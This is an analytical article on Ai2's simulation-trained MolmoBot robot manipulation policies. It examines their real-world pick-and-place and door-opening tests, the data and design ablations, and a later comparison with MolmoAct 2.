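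For the RB-Y1, Ai2 trained one such policy on picking up and placing objects and another on doors, drawers and cabinets. In simulated tests, both performed worse than the general MolmoBot policy, which covers all of these tasks. Deshpande and colleagues see the policies' small size as an advantage for later reinforcement learning in the simulator, where a policy must make very many attempts.

### What "trained entirely in simulation" covers

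All the robot recordings used to train the three kinds of policy came from the simulator. Ai2's pages for two of the RB-Y1 models, *MolmoBot-RBY1DoorOpening* and *MolmoBot-SPOC-RBY1Articulated*, both describe training on simulation data "without any real robot data". That phrase excludes only real robot data, which matters because none of the policies was trained from scratch.

MolmoBot started from Molmo2-4B, which had already learned from real images, videos and text. People made some of that material by hand. In its acknowledgements, *Molmo2* (2026) describes data from annotators recruited through Prolific, a service for finding paid study participants, as "crucial to Molmo2". MolmoBot-Pi0 started from PaliGemma, and MolmoBot-SPOC started from the SigLIP encoders, which had learned to match real pictures with text.

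An experiment in *π0* gives a rough idea of how much this earlier training matters. Physical Intelligence built a smaller policy, π0-small, without PaliGemma. After further training on clearing tables, setting them and bagging groceries, π0 followed instructions markedly better than π0-small. Detailed instructions from a human expert also helped π0 but gave π0-small little overall benefit. But π0-small has 470 million parameters and π0 has 3.3 billion, and Physical Intelligence acknowledged that it couldn't separate the effect of size from that of earlier training. Even π0-small used image encoders already trained on other data, so the experiment doesn't show what a policy could do without any earlier training on real images.

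This earlier training gave MolmoBot-Pi0 no advantage over π0, because both started from PaliGemma. The main MolmoBot policy had a different backbone, Molmo2, and scored 79.2% on real arms compared with 46.7% for MolmoBot-Pi0, although both learned from the same simulated recordings. Molmo2's knowledge of real images and videos may explain some of that gap, but the two policies also differ in their action heads, use of past frames and training settings.

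## Tests on real arms and real doors (March 2026)

Ai2 tested its policies on both kinds of real robot. FR3 arms made 120 attempts at tabletop tasks with each of five policies, while the RB-Y1 made only nine attempts to open a door, all with one policy. The tabletop test is good evidence of how well the policies pick things up and put them down, but the door test can show little more than whether the robot can open a door at all.

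### Forty tasks in four rooms

Deshpande and colleagues set up ten tasks in each of four rooms. The kitchen, workroom and bedroom were at one institution, and the office was at another. Each policy attempted every task three times, for 30 attempts per policy in each room. The five policies were MolmoBot, its single-frame version MolmoBot-Img, MolmoBot-Pi0, and Physical Intelligence's π0-DROID and π0.5-DROID.

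In all 40 tasks, the robot had to pick up a named object and put it in or on a named container. In the kitchen, a brown bowl and a black bowl stood on either side of the robot. In eight of the tasks there, it had to put a mug, a computer mouse, an apple or a banana in the brown bowl. The object started either between the bowls or closer to the black one. In the last two, all four objects were on the table and the robot had to put the mug in one bowl or the other.

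In the workroom, the robot had to put five objects onto a light blue tray or into a wooden box. A blue mug, a copper mug and a green timer were on the table together, so the policy had to use the instruction to pick the right one. The other two objects, a roll of blue tape and a wooden spoon, were on the table with a spork that the robot was meant to ignore.

In the bedroom, which had no table, a pill bottle, a lint roller, a banana and a tennis ball lay on a bed. The places to put them were a towel and a basket. The office had the widest range, with eight objects, seven containers and varying amounts of clutter. Several of the objects there were thin, such as knives, markers and scissors.

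An attempt succeeded if the object ended up stably in or on the right container within 900 actions, with no partial credit. The object had to stay in place for "a reasonable amount of time", which left the evaluator some discretion. A high-speed collision or other unsafe movement before the object was in place counted as a failure.

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter way to compare policies on the same equipment. Evaluators at seven universities requested two policies from a central server without learning which ones they were. The evaluator chose a scene and a task, ran both policies from closely matched starting conditions, and recorded a preference and a progress score from 0 to 100. The team made 612 comparisons of seven policies. As a check, they also tested every policy on every task. The ranking from the paired comparisons was closer to that exhaustive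 result than the ranking from a conventional test at a single site.

Deshpande and colleagues don't mention blinding, and an evaluator who knew which policy was Ai2's own could have scored its doubtful cases more generously. But the team has published recordings for every policy and task on the project page, so anyone can check the scoring. Success is usually obvious, for example whether a banana is in a bowl. The team also chose the rooms, objects and camera positions, which probably influenced the results more than any bias in scoring.

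### The results

The table gives successes out of 30 attempts in each room, and out of 120 in total.

| Policy | Workroom | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | 27 (90%) | 21 (70%) | 26 (87%) | 21 (70%) | 95 (79.2%) |
| MolmoBot-Img | 23 (77%) | 26 (87%) | 20 (67%) | 18 (60%) | 87 (72.5%) |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 18 (60%) | 16 (53%) | 7 (23%) | 15 (50%) | 56 (46.7%) |
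| π0.5-DROID | 8 (27%) | 19 (63%) | 3 (10%) | 17 (57%) | 47 (39.2%) |
| π0-DROID | 1 (3%) | 6 (20%) | 0 (0%) | 4 (13%) | 11 (9.2%) |

A 95% confidence interval is the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. The interval is about 71% to 85% for MolmoBot, which succeeded 95 times, and about 31% to 48% for π0.5-DROID, which succeeded 47 times. These ranges are far apart, so luck doesn't plausibly explain MolmoBot's lead.

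The intervals treat all 120 attempts as independent, although three attempts at one task with the same objects have a lot in common. Comparing whole tasks avoids that problem. MolmoBot had more successes than π0.5-DROID in 28 tasks, fewer in four and the same number in eight. If the two policies were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to four would occur about once in 50,000 tests.

There were only four rooms, and tasks in the same room share much of their surroundings, so the result is firm for these rooms but less certain for others. This makes later tests useful, such as the one on five kitchen tasks in *MolmoAct2* (2026).

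Ai2's headline figure of 79.2% also comes from the best of three closely related policies. MolmoBot-Img reached 72.5%, and a version of MolmoBot with two past frames reached 75.0%. Chance could easily produce differences this size, and the highest of several scores is usually partly luck. But all three did far better than π0.5-DROID, so the comparison doesn't depend on which one Ai2 chose.

The paper also contains a stray figure of 31.3% for π0.5-DROID's success rate on real robots, but its table of trials gives 47 of 120, or 39.2%. No whole number of successes out of 120 comes to 31.3%, so the figure is probably left over from an earlier round of tests with a different number of attempts.

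### Most of the lead comes from two rooms

MolmoBot had 48 more successes than π0.5-DROID. The margin was 23 in the bedroom, 19 in the workroom, 4 in the office and 2 in the kitchen.

In the workroom and bedroom together, MolmoBot succeeded in 53 of 60 attempts and π0.5-DROID in 11. In the kitchen and office, MolmoBot succeeded 42 times and π0.5-DROID 36 times, a difference that could well be due to chance. π0-DROID did badly everywhere, but ten of its 11 successes were in the kitchen and office. Something about the workroom and bedroom evidently made them much harder for the two policies trained on real data than for MolmoBot.

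One possible reason is the position of the outside camera. A policy may do worse when the camera is somewhere its training recordings rarely cover, and MolmoBot trained with cameras all around the workspace. In the kitchen, the outside camera was fixed near the robot's shoulder, much as in the DROID data, and the two policies' scores were closest there, at 70% and 63%.

The way Khazatsky and colleagues collected DROID gives this explanation some support. The two outside cameras stood on tripods mounted on the robot's desk, so they always filmed from nearby. But the tripods were adjustable, and collectors chose new views for each scene. The recording program also occasionally prompted them to move the cameras.

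Physical Intelligence's own experience suggests otherwise. Its *DROID Policies in openpi*, a guide to running these policies, describes π0.5-DROID as "fairly robust" and tells users they don't need to control the camera angle carefully. It says the policy could do simple pick-and-place tasks from a wide range of camera positions. The guide doesn't give success rates for different positions, though, and a "fairly robust" policy could still perform substantially worse from some of them.

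The camera is unlikely to be the whole cause. MolmoBot-Img succeeded 26 times in the kitchen and π0.5-DROID 19 times, although the camera position there should have suited π0.5-DROID. MolmoBot-Pi0 learned from the same randomly placed cameras as MolmoBot but succeeded in only seven of 30 attempts in the bedroom. Something else must have made the bedroom difficult, perhaps the bed itself, since a mattress, unlike a table, gives way under an object.

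The four rooms differ in objects and surfaces as well as camera position, so these results can't show how much each contributed. A direct test would change only the camera position in the workroom.

The practical value of MolmoBot's lead depends partly on where the camera can go. A laboratory with the standard DROID equipment can put its camera where π0.5-DROID works well, and the two policies may then be about equally good at many of these tasks. In a home, furniture may limit where the camera can go, so a policy that works from almost any position is more useful. Videos on the project page show MolmoBot working while someone moves the camera or changes the height of the table, but they come without a count of how often the policy failed.

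Deshpande and colleagues also ran two other policies in the kitchen. The version of MolmoBot with two past frames succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts, about the same as the main policy. The small policy, MolmoBot-SPOC, succeeded in 11, well short of π0.5-DROID's 19 but more than the 6 of π0-DROID, a much larger model.

### Choosing the right object and the right bowl

The kitchen totals for MolmoBot and π0.5-DROID are close, but the two policies failed at different tasks.

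| Policy | Object between the bowls | Object closer to the wrong bowl | Mug among all four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| MolmoBot-Img | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 4 of 6 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| π0.5-DROID | 11 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 4 of 6 |
| π0-DROID | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 6 |

π0.5-DROID did as well as MolmoBot when the object was between the bowls. When the object was closer to the black bowl, π0.5-DROID dropped from 11 successes to four, while MolmoBot stayed at about the same level. On the project page, Deshpande and colleagues write that leading VLAs are often drawn to nearby objects or containers and ignore the instruction, whereas MolmoBot policies follow it closely. The drop fits that description, but the object was also farther from the centre of the workspace in these tasks, so some of the failures may have been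 missed grasps.

MolmoBot's weak point in the kitchen was putting the mug in the brown bowl when the apple, banana and mouse were also on the table. It failed all six of those attempts but succeeded in all six without the other objects. It also succeeded in all six attempts with a banana on the cluttered bed, so clutter in general can't be the reason for the failures. The cause may have been something peculiar to that arrangement of objects. Without the two mug tasks, MolmoBot would have led in the kitchen by 21 successes to 15, so they partly explain the close result there, whatever the effect of the camera position.

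The workroom results also suggest that choosing the right object was part of the difficulty. With the tape and the spoon, π0.5-DROID succeeded in six of 12 attempts and MolmoBot in 11. With the two mugs and the timer, which stood together, π0.5-DROID succeeded in two of 18 attempts and MolmoBot in 16. The outside camera was presumably in much the same place for both groups of objects, so its position doesn't explain π0.5-DROID's drop. π0.5-DROID could also handle mugs, since it put one in a bowl in all three attempts in the office.

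Ai2 had given extra weight to training examples in which the colour of the container mattered, but in the workroom the colour of the object mattered instead. MolmoBot put the blue mug in the right place in all six attempts and the copper one in four, so it apparently applied colour words to objects as well.

Other tasks were difficult for every policy. The five policies together put a marker into a mug in only two of 15 attempts. A banana can land in a bowl in almost any position, but a marker has to go into a mug end first, so the gripper must hold it at the right angle and place it precisely. The office had several such thin objects, and MolmoBot's lead there was only 21 to 17.

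### The same network with real and simulated data

MolmoBot-Pi0 and π0-DROID share π0's architecture, so comparing them is a better test of the training data than comparing MolmoBot with π0.5-DROID. MolmoBot-Pi0, trained on Ai2's simulated data, succeeded in 46.7% of attempts, compared with 9.2% for π0-DROID, which was trained on real data. Deshpande and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data alone.

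The comparison does rule out the possibility that Ai2 merely built a better network, and the result doesn't depend on one favourable room:

| | Workroom | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot-Pi0 (simulated data) | 18 | 16 | 7 | 15 |
| π0-DROID (real data) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

In the kitchen, the camera position resembled those in the DROID data, yet MolmoBot-Pi0 still had more than twice as many successes. An unfamiliar camera position therefore can't explain the whole difference between these two policies.

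The comparison still can't isolate the effect of the data, because the two policies also differed in their training settings, and only MolmoBot-Pi0 had trained solely on the arm and the kind of task in the test. Physical Intelligence (2025) developed π0 for its own robots and warned people with other equipment that it "may or may not work for you". MolmoBot-Pi0's advantage could come from its narrower training, the wide variety of simulated scenes, or both.

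Physical Intelligence's guide lists a closer real-data match for MolmoBot-Pi0, a π0-style policy that also started from PaliGemma but trained only on DROID, which uses one kind of robot. Ai2 didn't include it among its five policies. Comparing it with MolmoBot-Pi0 would remove the effect of training on many kinds of robot, but the amount of training data would still differ, since the FR3 part of MolmoBot-Data is almost 14 times as long as DROID's 350 hours.

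π0-DROID's low score also doesn't reveal a general limit of real data. π0.5-DROID had four times as many successes, and its robot data came from real robots too. Physical Intelligence achieved this with a broader mixture of training data and new methods, such as having the policy predict intermediate goals. That raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, compared with 37.5 points for training π0's architecture on Ai2's data instead.

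MolmoBot-Pi0's lead over π0.5-DROID is much smaller, at 56 successes to 47, and could be due to chance. It also comes entirely from the workroom and bedroom. π0.5-DROID did better in the kitchen and office, with 36 successes to 31. The safest conclusion is that simulated demonstrations can bring π0's older architecture to about the level of π0.5-DROID at picking up and placing objects.

MolmoBot, trained on the same simulated demonstrations as MolmoBot-Pi0, succeeded 95 times to MolmoBot-Pi0's 56. Of the 39 additional successes, 19 were in the bedroom. The network and the way Ai2 trained it therefore seem to have mattered nearly as much as the change from π0's training data to Ai2's.

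### Nine attempts at three doors

For the real doors, Deshpande and colleagues used the RB-Y1 policy trained only on opening doors, not the general one. They chose three doors in different surroundings, each with its own texture and type of handle. The robot tried each door three times, from different starting positions.

All three were pull doors, which require a robot to grasp the handle precisely and keep hold of it while pulling. A robot can open many push doors by driving into them, even with a poor grip.

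| Door | Attempt | Gripped the handle | Opened the door | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | No | Hardware fault while gripping |
| 1 | 2 | No | No | Base collided with something |
| 1 | 3 | No | No | A joint reached its limit |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | No | Hardware fault while gripping |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Hardware fault while opening |
| 2 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Hardware fault while opening |
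| 3 | 1 | No | No | Base collided with something |
| 3 | 2 | No | No | Hardware fault on the approach |
| 3 | 3 | No | No | Gripper at the wrong angle |

The robot gripped the handle in four of the nine attempts and opened the door in two. Both successes were at the second door.

In five attempts, the robot triggered its own emergency stop. The gripper can't be reset during an attempt after such a stop, so a stop during the gripping phase made success impossible. Two of these attempts succeeded. In both, the robot was already holding the handle when the stop occurred, and it then finished opening the door.

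Without the faults, the policy might have succeeded in up to three more attempts, for a total of five out of nine. But the robot also failed in all four attempts that had no fault. Two ended when the base hit something, one when a joint reached its limit, and one because the gripper was at the wrong angle. These failures look like errors in how the policy moved the robot.

Deshpande and colleagues also suggest that the failures at the first and third doors occurred because both have the handle on the right, an arrangement that was under-represented in the training data. The robot gripped the handle in one of six attempts at these doors, compared with three of three at the second. With so few doors, other differences between them could also be responsible.

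If the side of the handle was the cause, Ai2 could easily fix the problem by generating more demonstrations with right-hand handles. It would also show how domain randomization can fail. The door demonstrations covered more than 15,000 scenes with varied lighting and textures, but that variety helps less if an ordinary kind of door is rare among them.

Nine attempts leave a very wide range of possible success rates. The lower limit $p_L$ of the exact 95% interval is the success rate at which two or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5%. The upper limit $p_U$ is the rate at which two or fewer would be equally unlikely:

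$$\sum_{k=2}^{9}\binom{9}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{9-k}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{9}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{9-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are about 3% and 60%, so the policy's true success rate on pull doors might be anywhere between them. Even 60% is below the 77.7% that the same policy reached with simulated doors. The uncertainty about doors in general is even greater, because the nine attempts involved only three doors.

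### What Ai2 wrote about mobile manipulation

In its release post, Ai2 wrote that its best model achieves zero-shot transfer to "real-world static and mobile manipulation tasks". The paper's abstract calls this transfer "effective" for both. The fixed FR3 arm, used for the static tasks, succeeded in 95 of 120 attempts, which justifies the word "effective". For mobile manipulation with the RB-Y1, the measured real-world evidence is two openings of a single door by a policy trained only on door opening.

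The two successful attempts matter because the robot had never touched a real door before the test and had to coordinate its base and arm to pull one open. These two successes support the project page's more modest statement that MolmoBot "can open doors zero-shot". The word "effective" suggests some reliability, which a success rate of two in nine doesn't show.

The published success rates for the RB-Y1 opening and closing drawers, cabinets and microwaves, and for it picking up and placing objects, come only from simulation. The release post also lists the drawer, cabinet and microwave tasks among those "evaluated on the RB-Y1", which many readers will take to mean the physical robot.

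## Which features of the data and training mattered (March 2026)

Ai2 had bet that more varied simulated environments, objects and cameras would close the sim-to-real gap. The tests on real arms show that a policy trained on such data can work, but not which kinds of variety it needed. Deshpande's team therefore trained more policies, changing one feature of the data or the training at a time. More demonstrations helped, but more environments made little difference, which the team hadn't expected. None of these experiments changed how varied the training cameras were.

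### One task and thirty real attempts

For the data experiments, Deshpande and colleagues used MolmoBot-Img, the version without past frames, and trained it only to pick things up. They generated a new dataset for each condition, with at most 50,000 demonstrations, or about 3% of the number in MolmoBot-Data. They trained each policy for 24,000 steps with 512 examples per step, for a total of about 12 million examples, or 6% of the number for the full MolmoBot-Img.

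The simulated test had 200 attempts, in houses and with objects that the policy hadn't trained on. In each attempt, the policy had 20 seconds to pick up the object. The outside camera was near the robot's shoulder, and its position varied slightly at random.

In the real-world test, in the workroom, the arm tried to pick up six objects five times each: a roll of tape, a mug, an aerosol can, a banana, a pill bottle and a wooden spoon. Each attempt followed an instruction such as "pick up the banana", and counted as a success if the evaluator judged that the object was at least about 2 cm above the table.

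Thirty attempts per policy are enough to detect only large differences. If a policy succeeds in 15 of them, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 31% to 69%. A second policy would need at least 24 successes for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A test this small would usually miss an improvement in the true rate from 50% to 65%, which would be well worth having.

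The simulated results are more precise. With 100 successes in 200 attempts, the 95% confidence interval is about 43% to 57%. However, the simulated test uses the same physics engine as the training data, so it can't reveal errors in the simulated physics.

### More demonstrations

The team trained policies on 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 demonstrations from the same 5,000 environments. Performance improved with the number of demonstrations, especially on the real robot. According to the paper, all three sets used the same 12,400 "object categories", but that figure is probably the number of individual objects, since MolmoSpaces has only about 2,800 kinds of object.

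Longer training can't explain the improvement, because all three policies trained for the same number of steps. Training therefore repeated each demonstration more often when there were fewer of them. If the demonstrations were about as long as the FR3's other pick-up recordings (4.8 seconds, or 72 moments), the training program used each moment about 17 times with 10,000 demonstrations and three or four times with 50,000.

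More demonstrations also meant more variety, even with a fixed list of environments and objects. Each new episode had its own camera positions, lighting and arrangement of objects, and often a different grasp. The policy probably practised with more objects too. If the program picks the target at random from $N$ objects in each of $n$ episodes, the expected number of different targets is

$$N\left(1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{n}\right)$$

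With $N = 12{,}400$, this gives about 6,900 objects for 10,000 demonstrations and 12,200 for 50,000. So the experiment somewhat supports a broad version of Ai2's hypothesis, that more variety of every kind helps, but it can't separate the effects of cameras, objects and grasps.

The experiment also tested only relatively small datasets. MolmoBot-Data has almost 16 times as many pick-up demonstrations for the FR3 as the largest set tested. Performance may have kept improving up to that number or levelled off well before it.

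### More kinds of object

Next, the team kept the number of demonstrations at 50,000 and varied the number of object classes from 10 to 100. More classes improved results in simulation, but performance on the real robot soon levelled off.

In this experiment's real-world test, an apple and a screwdriver replaced the tape and the spoon. Neither object belonged to any of the 100 classes, so both were unfamiliar to every policy. Deshpande and colleagues report that the policies did about equally well with familiar and unfamiliar classes.

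They suggest that many objects from a few classes provide enough different shapes for a policy to learn to pick things up, and that recognising a screwdriver depends on what the backbone learned from images and text before its robot training. This is plausible, since a gripper can hold a pill bottle much as it holds an aerosol can. But each policy made only ten attempts with unfamiliar classes, and five successes in ten, for example, would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 81%.

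The choice of test objects may also explain why the two tests disagreed. The simulated test used a wide range of objects from Objaverse, so adding classes made the training data more like the test. The real test used six everyday objects, most easy to grip. A real test with a hundred unusual objects might have shown a benefit from more classes.

Another result suggests that the backbone's earlier training doesn't make every unfamiliar object easy to handle. The team adapted part of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, to the DROID arm, which had to find a named grocery product and put it in a basket. With no other products in the scene, MolmoBot-Img succeeded in 78% of attempts with chocolate pudding but only 2% with butter, and averaged 36.6% over ten products. With the usual other products present, the average fell to 8%.

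Deshpande and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to packaging that looks different from the objects in MolmoBot-Data. They add that success seems to depend on accidental overlap between the benchmark's objects and the training data. If so, variety in the training objects still matters for some tasks, even if ten classes were enough for the workroom. But the grocery task also involved placing the product, so its results aren't directly comparable with those for picking objects up.

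### More environments

With the number of demonstrations again fixed at 50,000, training in more environments had little effect in simulation or on the real robot. Of the results, this one fits Ai2's hypothesis least well.

The team's explanation is that variety in shapes and interactions matters more than variety in backgrounds. The models that MolmoBot builds on had already learned from many real images, which may have made more simulated backgrounds unnecessary. Domain randomization could have had a similar effect, because new lighting and textures can make one room look like several.

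Deshpande and colleagues also note that each environment contains several rooms, so even the smallest set had many more backgrounds than environments. They say a firmer conclusion may require training with fewer environments than they tried. Performance might drop sharply with only a handful of houses, but the smallest set tested was too large to detect such a drop.

SPOC, Ai2's earlier navigation policy, benefited from training in more houses. This doesn't contradict the new result, because a robot searching for a mug has to deal with the layout of the building, while a fixed arm deals only with what is within reach. Opening doors and drawers probably falls between the two, since the fixtures and the space around them are part of the environment, but Ai2 didn't repeat the experiment for those tasks.

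The 73,200 scenes in the FR3's pick-up data may be far more than necessary. Setting up scenes took much of the computing time, so recording more episodes in each scene might reduce the time needed to generate future datasets. For picking up objects, MolmoSpaces' objects and grasps are probably more valuable than its large number of rooms.

### Absolute and relative joint targets

The team also tested choices in the policy's design, including whether to give each joint an absolute target (the angle to reach) or a relative one (a change from the current angle). They trained MolmoBot-Img once with each kind of target, using all the FR3 tasks and 200,000 steps.

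The two policies performed about equally well in simulation, but the one with absolute targets did much better on the real robot. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that absolute targets transfer better to real tasks. They describe the real-robot test inconsistently, in one place as picking up objects in the workroom and in another as three benchmarks.

The difference may come from how closely the real arm follows its commands. Suppose the policy sends eight commands that should each turn a joint by 1 degree, but the joint turns only 0.9 degrees before the next command arrives. If each target is relative to the joint's latest position, the shortfalls add up and the joint ends at 7.2 degrees. With absolute targets, the final target is still 8 degrees, so the arm can catch up. This would be less likely to be a problem in simulation, where the arm responds to commands as it did in the training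 data.

Other researchers found an advantage for relative targets. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (2026) compared relative and absolute targets using more than 500 trained models and 13,000 attempts on a real two-armed robot. According to *Action-space* (2026), a developer's research notes, the best combination in that study was flow matching with relative joint targets, which scored 88.0%, compared with 79.6% for absolute targets.

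The relative targets in that combination were measured from the joint's position at the start of each action chunk, so small shortfalls within a chunk did not add up. Targets measured from one step to the next did worse, according to the notes. Deshpande's team describes its own relative targets as changes from "current joint positions", which could mean either method. The policies in the other study also learned from only 100 to 500 demonstrations. These were probably recorded on the robot used in the test, and if so, the policies had no sim-to-real gap. Absolute targets may therefore be better for simulation-trained policies without being better in general.

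This matters for the RB-Y1, because Ai2's policies for that robot use relative targets for the arms and torso. The team didn't publish a comparison with absolute targets on the RB-Y1, so it's unclear whether this choice contributed to the failures with real doors.

### Noise levels and past frames

In flow matching, $\tau$ sets how much noise the training program mixes into a demonstrated action. The team trained MolmoBot-Img with one, two, four or eight values of $\tau$ per example. In simulation, performance rose with each increase. On the real robot, the pattern was less regular, and four values worked best.

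Ai2 used eight values for its final policies, which was reasonable. The simulated results improved with each increase in the number of values, but if the number made no difference, they would still come out in that order one time in 24, so this is only moderate evidence for using more values. Four values did best in the real-world test, but each policy had only 30 attempts. Any of the four settings could easily have come first if all were equally good, so this result is weak evidence against eight.

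To separate the effect of past frames from that of the 50,000 extra training steps that came with them, the team gave MolmoBot-Img the same extra training without past frames and called the result MolmoBot-Img+. The three policies then did the ten pick-and-place tasks in the workroom, with 30 attempts each:

| Policy | Past frames | Extra training | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
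| MolmoBot-Img | None | No | 23 (76.7%) | 58% to 90% |
| MolmoBot-Img+ | None | Yes | 25 (83.3%) | 65% to 94% |
| MolmoBot | One | Yes | 27 (90.0%) | 73% to 98% |

The extra training and the past frame each appeared to account for half of the improvement, but each half was a difference of two successes in 30 attempts, which could easily be chance. Deshpande and colleagues also say that their tests can't determine how much the extra training contributed.

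Past frames probably don't have a large effect on these tasks. In the kitchen, MolmoBot-Img did better than MolmoBot. The project page reports average success rates across seven simulated tasks of 61.6% without past frames, 64.1% with one and 62.4% with two. None of the design experiments swapped the backbone or the action head, so they can't explain the much larger gap between MolmoBot-Img and MolmoBot-Pi0.

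### The cameras and other untested features

The team didn't separately test the effects of randomizing object placement, lighting and camera position, so the experiments can't fully support the project page's claim that this randomization "drives the sim-to-real transfer capability" of the policies. To test one of these features, the team would need to train one policy with it randomized and another without, then compare them on a real robot. Tobin's team did this kind of experiment in 2017.

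The nearest evidence on cameras comes from changing their position during the test. In two simulated tests of picking up objects, the main difference was the outside camera. It stood near the robot's shoulder in one test and anywhere around the workspace in the other. The project page gives these success rates, in per cent:

| Policy | Camera near the shoulder | Camera anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot | 64.0 | 63.7 |
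| MolmoBot-Img | 61.4 | 62.1 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 33.3 | 39.8 |
| π0.5-DROID | 7.0 | 8.0 |

The MolmoBot policies, which trained with randomly placed cameras, coped well with unusual camera positions. π0.5-DROID didn't get worse either, but its success rate was already so low that it had little room to fall. Neither these tests nor the real-world tests in the kitchen, where the camera position was familiar, show how MolmoBot would have performed if it had trained with a fixed camera.

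In the simulated tests, MolmoBot's success rate was 66.8% with images from MuJoCo's standard renderer, which had produced its training images, and 64.0% with a more realistic renderer that was new to it. The policy therefore tolerates some change in appearance, possibly because of the randomized lighting and textures, the backbone's earlier training on real images, or both.

Some other features have no published comparison, including the variation in friction and mass, the deliberate errors in the script's movements, the recorded retries and the frozen image encoder. A laboratory that wants to repeat the method with fewer resources therefore has little guidance on which of these it could leave out.

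Camera variety would be one of the easier features to test, because MolmoBot-Data includes both a nearly fixed shoulder view and random views of every FR3 episode. A researcher could train one policy on each kind of view, using the same 50,000 demonstrations, without running the simulator again.

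## How later policies compared with MolmoBot (May to November 2026)

On 5 May 2026, eight weeks after MolmoBot, Ai2 released MolmoAct 2, a VLA that learned its movements from real robots. In a real kitchen, MolmoAct 2 scored 87.1% and MolmoBot scored 48.4%. MolmoBot had scored 79.2% in Ai2's own 120-attempt test. In Ai2's simulator, MolmoBot scored much higher than MolmoAct 2.

### MolmoAct 2 learned from real demonstrations

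*MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes three main sources of robot data. The largest is 720 hours of teleoperation, collected over two months with pairs of fairly cheap YAM arms. Another 184 hours come from 377 people who had shared recordings of SO-100 and SO-101 arms, which are cheaper still. The third is DROID, from which the team kept 74,604 successful demonstrations, or about 330 hours after cutting long pauses.

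The total is about 1,230 hours, a quarter as many as the simulated hours used to train MolmoBot's FR3 policies. Only the DROID part shows the arm used in the kitchen test. The team also added some smaller public datasets of real recordings.

The backbone is a version of Molmo2 trained further on 3.3 million examples about pointing, distances and matching objects between camera views. Robot training had three stages. In the first, the model predicted movements as if they were text, using a program that compresses one second of motion into a short string of tokens. The team then added an action head that uses flow matching, much like MolmoBot's. Finally, they trained a separate copy for each kind of robot, including one trained on DROID alone.

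On the DROID arm, MolmoAct 2 predicts one second of movement and carries out all of it before taking in new images. MolmoBot takes in new images about twice as often. Ai2's release post, *MolmoAct 2* (2026), lists this gap between images as one of MolmoAct 2's two main weaknesses, because the robot can't adjust if it bumps into something partway through a movement. The other is that the model needs extra training for any robot outside the three kinds it was trained on.

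### The kitchen test

Fang and colleagues compared three policies on five tasks, giving each policy 15 attempts at each task. None of the policies had trained in that kitchen or with those objects.

| Task | MolmoAct 2 | MolmoBot | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on a plate | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
| Pipette in a tray | 13 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Red cube inside a roll of tape | 14 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
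| Knife in a box | 14 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Several objects in a bowl (partial credit) | 62.0% | 28.6% | 46.2% |
| Published average | 87.1% | 48.4% | 45.2% |

The paper reports that MolmoAct 2 beat MolmoBot "by 38.7%". This figure is the difference in percentage points (87.1 − 48.4 = 38.7). In relative terms, MolmoAct 2's score was 80% higher.

The averages include partial credit on the bowl task, so they aren't pure success rates. Each attempt scored 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1, presumably a third of a point for each of three objects. MolmoBot's five attempts in one layout averaged 33.0%, for a total of 1.65, which would be impossible if any attempt had scored 1. The same arithmetic for the other layouts and policies shows that MolmoAct 2 filled the bowl completely in six of 15 attempts, while MolmoBot and π0.5-DROID never did.

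Ai2 gave no partial credit in March. By that standard, MolmoAct 2 succeeded in 62 of 75 attempts (83%), MolmoBot in 32 (43%) and π0.5-DROID in 27 (36%). MolmoAct 2's lead remains very large, but the gap between the other two policies is too small to show which is better.

### Why MolmoBot scored lower than in March

π0.5-DROID did about as well in this kitchen as in Ai2's March test, where it had succeeded in 39.2% of attempts. So the new test wasn't simply harder for everyone. It was harder for MolmoBot in particular.

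The choice of tasks is probably part of the reason. In March, most of the targets were roomy containers such as bowls, trays and baskets. On the most similar new task, putting an apple on a plate, MolmoBot still succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts. It did much worse at lowering a cube into a roll of tape and picking up a flat knife. It had already struggled with thin objects in March.

The bowl task also required moving more than one object per attempt, which MolmoBot had not been trained to do. In each of its pick-and-place demonstrations, the arm moves a single object and then returns to its starting position. MolmoBot's scores amount to 13 objects in 15 attempts, about what one would expect from a policy that puts one object in the bowl and then stops.

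The layout of the objects mattered even more. Fang and colleagues tried each task in three layouts, five times each. These are the successes out of 20 for the four tasks without partial credit:

| Layout | MolmoAct 2 | MolmoBot | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 10 | 13 |
| 2 | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 19 | 16 | 2 |

In the third layout, MolmoBot's success rate was 80%, almost exactly its March result, and π0.5-DROID nearly always failed. In the other two, π0.5-DROID did better than MolmoBot. MolmoBot's March lead had also come mostly from two of the four rooms, so both tests suggest that how the two policies compare depends heavily on the scene.

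The outside camera is a less likely cause. The team kept it in the same position for all three policies and didn't try to match any training dataset, which should have suited MolmoBot. However, MolmoBot had trained with this camera 20 to 80 cm from the centre of the workspace, so a more distant camera would have been unfamiliar to it too.

MolmoAct 2 performed better and more consistently than MolmoBot, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of real versus simulated data, because the two policies also differ in their backbones, training stages and action heads. π0.5-DROID had trained on far more real data than MolmoAct 2 and came last. Still, the result rules out one interpretation of the March test, that policies trained on real data had reached a performance limit that training in simulation could exceed.

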